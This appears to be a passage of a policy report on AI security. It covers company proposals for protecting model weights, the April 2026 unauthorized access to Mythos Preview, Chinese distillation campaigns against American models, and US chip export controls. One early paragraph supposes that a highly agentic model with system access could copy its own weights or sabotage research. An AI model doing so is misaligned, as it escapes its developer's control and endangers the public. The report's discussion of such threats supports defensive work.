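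Anthropic suggested using procurement requirements to reward better security in systems that serve the federal government. Companies would meet the requirements to win contracts, so no new law would be needed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests a similar use for a security standard, which governments could write into purchasing and export conditions. The standard would start from current best practice and rise in phases to a level of security that can resist a sophisticated state. Procurement requirements have limited reach, however, because a company could run its government service in a well-guarded facility and keep training its models somewhere less secure, unless the contract covered both.

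Anthropic's last security request was for a study of the safeguards that highly agentic models might need. The worry is that a model with access to a company's systems could itself copy out the weights or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a form of insider threat. They think defenses against spies would provide much of the protection needed, but their first draft has no measures specifically for threats from models.

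### The two proposals of June 2026

The 2025 requests were mostly for government help. A year later, OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework would put duties on the companies themselves.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must protect | Unreleased model weights | Weights, training and running systems, partners' access, internal development |
| Against whom | Intruders and insiders | Intruders and insiders |
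| How strongly | Not specified | In proportion to the harm of a breach |
| Who checks | Assessors certified by CAISI, who would look at model security periodically | The company, through regular penetration tests |
| What the government learns | Assessors' findings, and cases of unauthorized access to sensitive weights | Categories of weaknesses and progress on fixing them; theft or malicious alteration of weights within 15 days |
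| Outside testers | Companies stay free to share models with trusted testers | Testers with privileged access must have security to match |

OpenAI's version is much shorter and doesn't define "unreleased". The word most naturally means weights that the company hasn't published, which would include those of the model behind ChatGPT. If a court read it to mean models not yet on sale, the rule would stop protecting a model's weights on the day the product launched. Congress could prevent this by defining the term.

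In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its own defenses. Anthropic wants them to target weights, algorithmic secrets and training systems, and to test what a disloyal employee could do. The agency would learn only the types of weakness found and whether the company had fixed them. That limit makes sense, because a detailed list of every leading developer's weaknesses would make the agency an attractive target for spies. But officials would have to rely on the company's own account of how serious the weaknesses were. Anthropic would support trials of tests that the government runs, alone or with the company, which would let officials judge this for themselves.

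OpenAI's certified assessors would be more independent than a company's own testers, while Anthropic's framework covers more of the places where a theft could start. A law could easily include both the independent assessors and the wider coverage.

Neither proposal ties its duty to RAND's security levels. "Scaled to the consequences" is a sensible principle, since a weak model doesn't need the strongest protection, but one company could read it as requiring SL2 and another, with an equally dangerous model, as requiring SL4. An agency could remove most of this ambiguity by stating which dangerous capabilities call for which level.

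### Promises and breaches

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December. Such policies call for stronger safeguards, including security, for more dangerous models. RAND reviewed such policies in 2024 and found that they hadn't yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Meta made the narrower promise that it would secure its unreleased frontier weights and give access only to people "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

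Outside assessments of companies' security practices are rare. One hint comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, who said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's five-level scale rules this out from SL2 upward, so any company that allowed it would have failed a basic requirement of the second level. The speaker expected the practice to become less common.

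In 2024, RAND counted one leading model that had leaked, and perhaps a second. Its sources describe Meta's first Llama model, whose weights appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND also cites older break-ins at large technology companies, including Google, and the theft of Microsoft source code in 2022. These incidents didn't involve model weights, but the firms had far larger security teams than a young AI company has. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* adds that the Action Plan came soon after criminal charges over alleged thefts.

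No state is known to have stolen a frontier model, but a theft could have gone undetected or undisclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of the best-funded state operations they know about. Skilled intruders also often stay hidden for years, and stolen weights are harder to notice because copying them leaves the original in place.

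The best-documented recent breach happened at Anthropic in April 2026, when a handful of people in a private online chat group got access to Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, recounts Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped them work out where to find the model. They had reportedly kept using it, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and said it had no evidence that the breach had affected its core systems or anything beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web.

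The reports describe unauthorized use, with no sign that anyone took the weights, although the headline says "leaked". Anthropic could still shut the users out, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen a copy. But the company had called this model too dangerous to release, and the weak point was a supplier. One security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach "was bound to happen", because about 40 companies had access and thousands of people at those companies probably worked with the model. The executive also assumed, without offering evidence, that China already had access.

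Two months later, Anthropic's framework called for security rules covering partners and outside evaluators, which would address the kind of weakness that the April breach exposed. But its proposed rule on reporting incidents covers only stolen or maliciously altered weights and actual harm, so a company might not have to tell the government that unauthorized people had access to its restricted model for two weeks. OpenAI's wording, "unauthorized access to sensitive model weights", probably wouldn't cover such a case either.

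### What stronger protection costs

Strong security makes researchers' work harder. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical failure. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Controlled software interfaces ease the problem, because most researchers need to run experiments on a model but very few need to copy it.

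A company that accepts these burdens alone may fall behind a rival that doesn't, much as with testing. A legal duty would place the same burdens on other American developers, but not on Chinese ones. The Task Force instead proposes preparing the buildings and hardware now and putting off the measures that cause daily inconvenience until a company needs them. This is less burdensome, but companies would have to recognize the need at least six months ahead, because finishing the work can't undo a theft that has already happened.

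Stricter vetting could also shut out foreign researchers. The US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and AI companies recruit worldwide. Faster clearances would help citizens, but a company that kept its most important work for cleared staff would lose some of its best people or leave them with lesser projects. Thiergart and colleagues use a private system of five tiers, the highest of which includes interviews with the candidate and people who know them. A company could in principle apply that system to staff of any nationality. The draft's list of open questions begins with whether private vetting can catch an agent of a major intelligence service.

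If it can't, the SL5 draft suggests classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Each would give the government more influence over the companies. Officials who vet researchers would influence whom a company employs, and officials who decide who sees a warning could leave out a company they dislike. As with a power to stop releases, developers would be safer if the law defined these powers and allowed appeals. Refusing government help altogether would be worse, since even the draft, which was written in the private sector, questions whether companies can match a state's resources on their own.

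Anthropic warned in 2025 that a shortage of American electricity could push developers to train models or store weights in countries with cheap power, where the host government might steal or seize them. RAND agrees that defense is much harder where local intelligence services use their powers against companies on their own soil. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new American power for AI by 2027, which would also serve its commercial interests.

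### Companies that publish their weights

Most of these measures make no sense for a model whose weights are free to download. RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. But a company that publishes some weights still has secrets to protect. Meta, for example, released Llama 2 for anyone to modify while promising to guard its unreleased frontier models. A company may also need time to test a model and warn defenders before publishing it, and an early theft would take that time away.

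OpenAI's proposal protects only unreleased weights, so it would not restrict their publication. Anthropic's might have the same effect, because stealing weights that are already freely available causes no further harm. The main decision therefore comes before release, and RAND says it should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access. In the Action Plan, the White House encouraged open-weight models and also wanted better protection for American AI. These goals are compatible as long as somebody can tell which models should be released openly and which should be protected.

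Supporters of open models have long argued that the danger from published weights is exaggerated. VentureBeat quoted a 2023 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which called the evidence of added risk "quite limited". The evidence has grown since, including AISI's and CAISI's findings on the hacking skills of Chinese open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of such models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

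That gap also limits the value of stealing a model. If the best free models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated, then a thief who steals a leading model gains roughly that much time. An ordinary criminal would find it far easier to wait than to break into a guarded data center. But four months could be very valuable to a state that wants to attack before defenders have repaired their systems. Stealing a company's most advanced internal model could also be very valuable if that model can speed up the building of the next one.

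## What do developers want done about rivals who train on their models' outputs?

Through distillation, a rival can profit from a model without stealing its weights. It buys access, saves the model's answers and trains its own model on them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic complained to Congress that Chinese developers were doing this to American models. Both companies wanted developers to be able to share evidence about such threats, and Anthropic also wanted the government to penalize the companies responsible.

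### How one model learns from another's answers

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of training one company's model on another's outputs. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

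Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other one the student. The student goes through the teacher's answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error on each token is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if p is 0.9, it is about 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Answers that show the working are especially valuable because the student learns the steps as well as the result. Anthropic keeps Claude's full reasoning from customers partly for this reason, and much of the dispute is about attempts to extract it.

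Distillation copies only the behavior shown in the collected answers, so it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model at once. Distillation also requires the rival to have a trained model to start from and chips to train it further. But the security measures that protect weights don't stop distillation, because the developer itself sends out the answers.

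AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a copier may be breaching a contract without breaking a law. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) therefore reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, unauthorized, industrial-scale campaigns. These campaigns often use stolen credit cards and login details, which is a crime regardless of how the copier uses the outputs.

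The companies call this a security problem as well as a commercial one because a distilled model can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers they learned from had little to do with either. If so, training the original model to refuse questions about pathogens would not be enough to keep the ability from spreading. Another Reuters investigation, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to China's armed forces use distillation widely.

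### The accusations and their numbers

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the House that most such activity came from China.

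On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On June 10, it wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, about a larger campaign that it attributed to Alibaba, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic published new totals in September.

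| Anthropic's report | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
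| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges in the February report. By July, Anthropic was attributing about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks, though better detection may explain some of the increase. The September report covered seven Chinese developers. The others were Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

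Some of the exchanges may not have become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is right, part of the traffic came from the two companies using Claude to serve their customers, whose private data went to an American company without their knowledge.

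Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says other firms had in some cases seen the same actors. Outsiders can't check most of this. The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September figures either.

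### The advisory of September 8

The US government then made a broader accusation. In a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

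An advisory from three security agencies carries more weight than a letter from a competitor, but it isn't a fully independent check because, according to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. They may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, although they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

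The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core", but scale can't establish that. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text (a guess), the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 15 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. That 2% could still matter far more than its size suggests, because it would consist of strong answers to difficult tasks. Its value depends on how much worse the model would have been without it.

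### What developers asked for and what they got

The requests range from modest help with sharing information to penalties that could affect trade between the two countries.

| Request | Action by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Channels for developers to report attacks and defenses to a government agency and to one another, in Anthropic's June framework | Partly granted: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and the security agencies have urged wider sharing |
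| Legal certainty for companies that share threat intelligence, in OpenAI's June blueprint | Official encouragement to share, which does not itself protect a company from an antitrust suit |
| Stricter checks on customers, as part of a joint effort with cloud providers | Mostly left to companies: Anthropic tightened its own checks, and the agencies advised on suspicious patterns of use |
| Penalties for Chinese developers, in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba | The White House promised in April to explore measures; by early July it had held back from a planned blacklisting |
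| Tighter chip controls, which Anthropic linked to distillation in February | Granted in part: a rule in force since November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in foreign data centers |

The government's first formal response was an April 23 memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). The memo promised information sharing and work on best practices. China's Fudan University, in a critique of the campaign against distillation, notes that both houses of Congress are also advancing bills on the subject.

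Rivals can get around customer checks through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so users there go through resellers known as transfer stations. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, explains that these services also supply students, professors and programmers, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Intermediaries forge identity documents, and some travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass the checks in person. Resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges, so a developer can train on Claude's answers without opening an account, and banning accounts won't recover records already sold.

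The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. This might work against a buyer of records too, but it could harm honest customers. A company that asks Claude thousands of similar questions for ordinary business reasons could look like a copier, and it might never learn why its answers got worse. Anthropic says it wants defenses that don't affect legitimate users. An independent check on how often the system wrongly flags legitimate users would help show whether Anthropic has succeeded.

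Penalties would avoid that problem by targeting the companies directly. In its letter, Anthropic urged the government to "penalize bad behavior" and noted that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and operates in the United States. In June the Commerce Department was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. But according to Uren, the administration did not go ahead, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Talks have achieved little so far. When American officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting on real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

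### Has copying closed the gap?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the first view supports the case for tighter controls and the second gives Chinese engineers more of the credit.

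Better evidence comes from how two companies fared when copying became harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said such safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has since begun distilling those two companies' models. Uren had predicted in July that the gray market would adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. Moonshot's switch supports this, but the delays suggest that developers' own defenses work better than he expected. The switch is also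 a good reason to share evidence, since one developer's defenses may send the copier to another.

These reports show that distillation matters to both companies, but not that it matters most. They rest on a few anonymous sources, and the new chip rule took effect in the same month. The largest delay the sources predict comes from chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23 and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, it is an engineering gain of the kind the two insiders described, although Z.ai may have used distilled data in that model too.

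To measure directly how much distillation helps, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare them on private tests. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" from distillation in its own research on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It published no figures, so nobody can use that result to estimate how many months distillation takes off the American lead. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

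Test results are consistent with that picture but don't prove it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks in July, DW reported, but it did much worse than the best American models on the British and American institutes' simulated network attack. A model trained on another model's outputs may do best on the kinds of task those outputs covered. But leaked test questions could produce the same pattern.

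Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason to keep chip controls. It argues that people wrongly take China's progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress comes from American models. It adds that copying on a large scale itself requires advanced chips. Training the new model does require them, but the answers it is trained on come from the American developer's own chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power for this reason, because they can reuse many times an answer that took a lot of computing to produce. Anthropic's argument could also fit almost any result, since supporters could attribute slow Chinese progress to the controls and fast progress to widespread copying. It would be more convincing if they said in advance how much they expect Chinese developers to slow down once the copying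 stops.

### The charge of a double standard

On September 9 China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

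Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models. The investment firm Sequoia Capital says in *America’s Open-Model Paradox* that Western developers also use Chinese models to train their own. Much of this differs from what Anthropic alleges, because the Chinese companies published those models for others to build on and anyone can download them without a false identity.

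American developers have a harder time answering the older complaint that they trained their own models on books, articles and websites, often without the owners' permission. Authors and publishers have sued, arguing much as Anthropic does about Claude that someone took their work and used it to build a competitor. Developers can reply that reading a public web page doesn't involve stolen credit cards, and that copying a novel doesn't strip the safeguards from a model that could help make a weapon. Those are good reasons to act against fraud and dangerous models, but they don't establish a general right to control what others learn from a model's answers. Such a right would also be awkward for the developers, because their own models learned so much from other people's writing.

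## Which limits on chip exports have developers asked for, and which have they opposed?

Anthropic has other reasons besides distillation for wanting tighter chip controls. It began asking for specific new limits in early 2025, well before it accused anyone of copying Claude. Nvidia has opposed most new limits. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accept that the United States should keep some chips from China, but each wanted to change how the Diffusion Rule treated other countries.

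### How a chip control works

BIS requires a license to export chips above a performance threshold to certain places and buyers, and it tells its officials how to judge applications. They almost always refuse under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" has them weigh each application individually. BIS can therefore loosen a control substantially without changing the list of controlled chips, as it did in January 2026.

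Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. American rules apply to these chips because they cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The rules can also depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, advanced chips sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary have required a license even if the subsidiary operates outside China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this on May 31, 2026, because the end of the Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure.

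The first controls, in October 2022, caught chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the result, the H800. A year later BIS closed that route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

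Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. According to a footnote, this figure relies on a shortcut for data containing many zeros. BIS doesn't count the shortcut. Without it, the figure is half as large, about 989.5 trillion, so the H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

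The main limit in the 2023 rule is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A lower band for somewhat weaker chips starts at 2,400 for most large chips, and the H20 is 32 points below that. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that exporters had to notify the government about certain chips just under the main threshold. BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling many small, powerful chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls in the lower band if its density reaches 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. These near misses suggest that Nvidia designed the chip around the rule. Doing so is legal, and fixed thresholds encourage it.

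### Why a slow chip can write quickly

TPP measures arithmetic, but a model that is generating text often has to wait for its memory. To produce each token for a single user, the chip reads all the model's active weights from memory, then does a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them. The most it can produce is therefore

tokens per second ≈ memory speed ÷ size of the weights

The last column below applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. The chip figures come from Nvidia's data sheets.

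| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic power but writes about a fifth faster for one user. The advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for everybody. Then arithmetic becomes the limit. With 8-bit operations, the H20 could produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second for all its users together, and the H100 about 14,100. The H20 stays ahead until roughly 44 users share a chip. (This ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, which helps the H20 when conversations are long.)

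Fast generation also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training reinforces what worked. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing. Anthropic made this point in its March 2025 letter to argue that the H20 chip was a loophole, even though it performed poorly in the initial stage of training.

### Anthropic's four requests

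Putting the H20 under control was the first item on Anthropic's list. The other three dealt with chips that reach China through third countries.

Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for a well-run training job, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about six days and 10²⁶ in about two months. A government hosting such a site could train a frontier model on it or let someone else do it.

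The next request concerned the orders of just under 1,700 H100s that the Diffusion Rule let middle-tier buyers place without review. At the same 40% utilization, that many chips would take almost six months to perform 10²⁵ operations, which is slow for a leading developer but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. With 1,700 H100s, a developer could repeat that run in about 68 days. Because the allowance applied to each company separately, a smuggler with ten shell companies could collect almost 17,000 chips.

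Anthropic asked for a lower threshold but didn't name one. It wanted the four agencies on the government's End-User Review Committee to balance the smuggling risk against the burden on honest customers. A university or hospital might well want a few hundred chips, so any threshold low enough to stop smugglers would also delay some honest orders.

Anthropic's last request was for more money for BIS to enforce the rules, though it gave no figure. This is the least controversial item on the list. Google also asked for it, and even a company that wants looser controls benefits when officials answer license applications quickly.

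At the end of April 2025, two weeks before companies had to start complying, Anthropic publicly supported the Diffusion Rule but asked for changes along these lines. It said smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly and among live lobsters. Nvidia called these stories "tall tales" and said American firms should focus on innovation.

### Amodei's case after DeepSeek

American technology shares fell in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, and many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disputed this that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3, the model R1 was built on, was roughly in line with existing trends. By his account, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost.

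He also disputed that cheaper training makes chips less important. When a method lets a developer do four times as much with each chip, the developer usually trains a better model on the same number of chips rather than buying fewer. If both sides have the method, the one with more chips stays ahead. This argument is persuasive for companies competing to have the best model, but weaker for a state that needs only a model good enough for a particular job, such as finding flaws in old software, because cheaper training brings that model within reach.

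Amodei expected that powerful AI, as Anthropic defines it, would need millions of chips. If China could get that many, he wrote, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might take a commanding and possibly lasting lead. He noted that DeepSeek's reported stock of about 50,000 chips included some that export rules had never banned, or had not yet banned when DeepSeek acquired them, and he took this as a reason to close gaps in the rules quickly.

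Amodei's language became stronger as export policy loosened. At Davos in January 2026, he called the decision to sell H200s to China crazy and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison overstates the case, since chips, unlike nuclear weapons, have many peaceful uses. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he called chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and said that withholding them might be the single most important step available.

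### What the companies disliked about the Diffusion Rule

*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places and companies willing to accept security conditions. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries were each capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington.

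A large cloud company could avoid the country caps by getting approval as a trusted operator, but it then had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put at most 70,000 of them in India, however many customers it had there. These rules help explain Google's complaint about "disproportionate burdens" on cloud providers.

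Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the middle tier included friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. He argued that customers there would worry about running short of American chips and might turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft asked the administration to drop the caps on these countries but keep the security standards for data centers. Its objection was narrower than Nvidia's because Microsoft did not oppose the restrictions on China itself.

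In March 2025 OpenAI proposed assigning countries to tiers by their conduct. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" could join the top tier. Those that had failed to stop controlled chips from reaching China would be in the middle tier until they improved, and China and a few countries aligned with it would stay in the bottom tier. Poland, which the Biden rule had left off its list of 18 countries, could move up by making commitments. American officials would have a good deal of discretion, since they would decide whose AI principles were democratic enough.

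Meta, one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, has said much less about exporting them. In its March 2025 reply to the White House, it focused on open-weight models and warned against export controls on them. SpaceXAI has not been prominent in the debate over chip exports either.

Nvidia objected to the controls altogether. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls on China a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who can't buy its chips buy Huawei's instead and learn to program for them. That would give Huawei money to improve its chips, and other countries might eventually run their AI on Chinese technology. Amodei accepts that China will try to build its own chips, but he thinks it will take years to make enough good ones, and he considers those years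 the most important.

After dropping the rule in May 2025, the Trump administration made separate deals with some governments, starting that month with the United Arab Emirates. Such deals can set different terms for each country, whereas Anthropic had asked for agreements between governments as a condition for every high-risk country.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

The government met Anthropic's first request within weeks. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its connections to other chips. Officials had thus accepted that limits based on TPP alone left out something important. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

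The ban lasted three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration then assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued, much as Nvidia had, that selling China weaker American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Anthropic objected to the reversal. Altman was doubtful about the controls themselves. He told CNBC that a government might restrict the wrong thing, or that China would build its own factories or find other ways around the limits.

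On December 8, 2025, Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance and faster memory.

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves a chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits leave room for the H200 and, only just, for AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is still far over the line. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter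 has to certify several things:

- American customers have enough supply, and sales to China won't delay their orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer will check its customers and block unauthorized remote users.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

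The 50% cap allows very large sales to China. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could sell China up to 500,000, with a combined 7.9 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap for Poland or India was a tenth of that.

Laboratory testing also helps the government collect its share. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that they would presumably face a 25% tariff on entry. The government may collect the money through an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

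### Should American customers come first?

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Congress must pass that bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone.

Microsoft publicly supported the act, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff of its support. Anthropic also supported it. Cloud companies compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips, so the act would have helped their business as well as serving its security purpose. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. Congress left the act out of the final bill in December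 2025, the same week Trump announced the H200 sales.

The January rule includes part of the idea, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. The act would have put this requirement into law. BIS can change its own rule without asking Congress, and it published this one in final form without first asking for comments.

### The November 2026 rule

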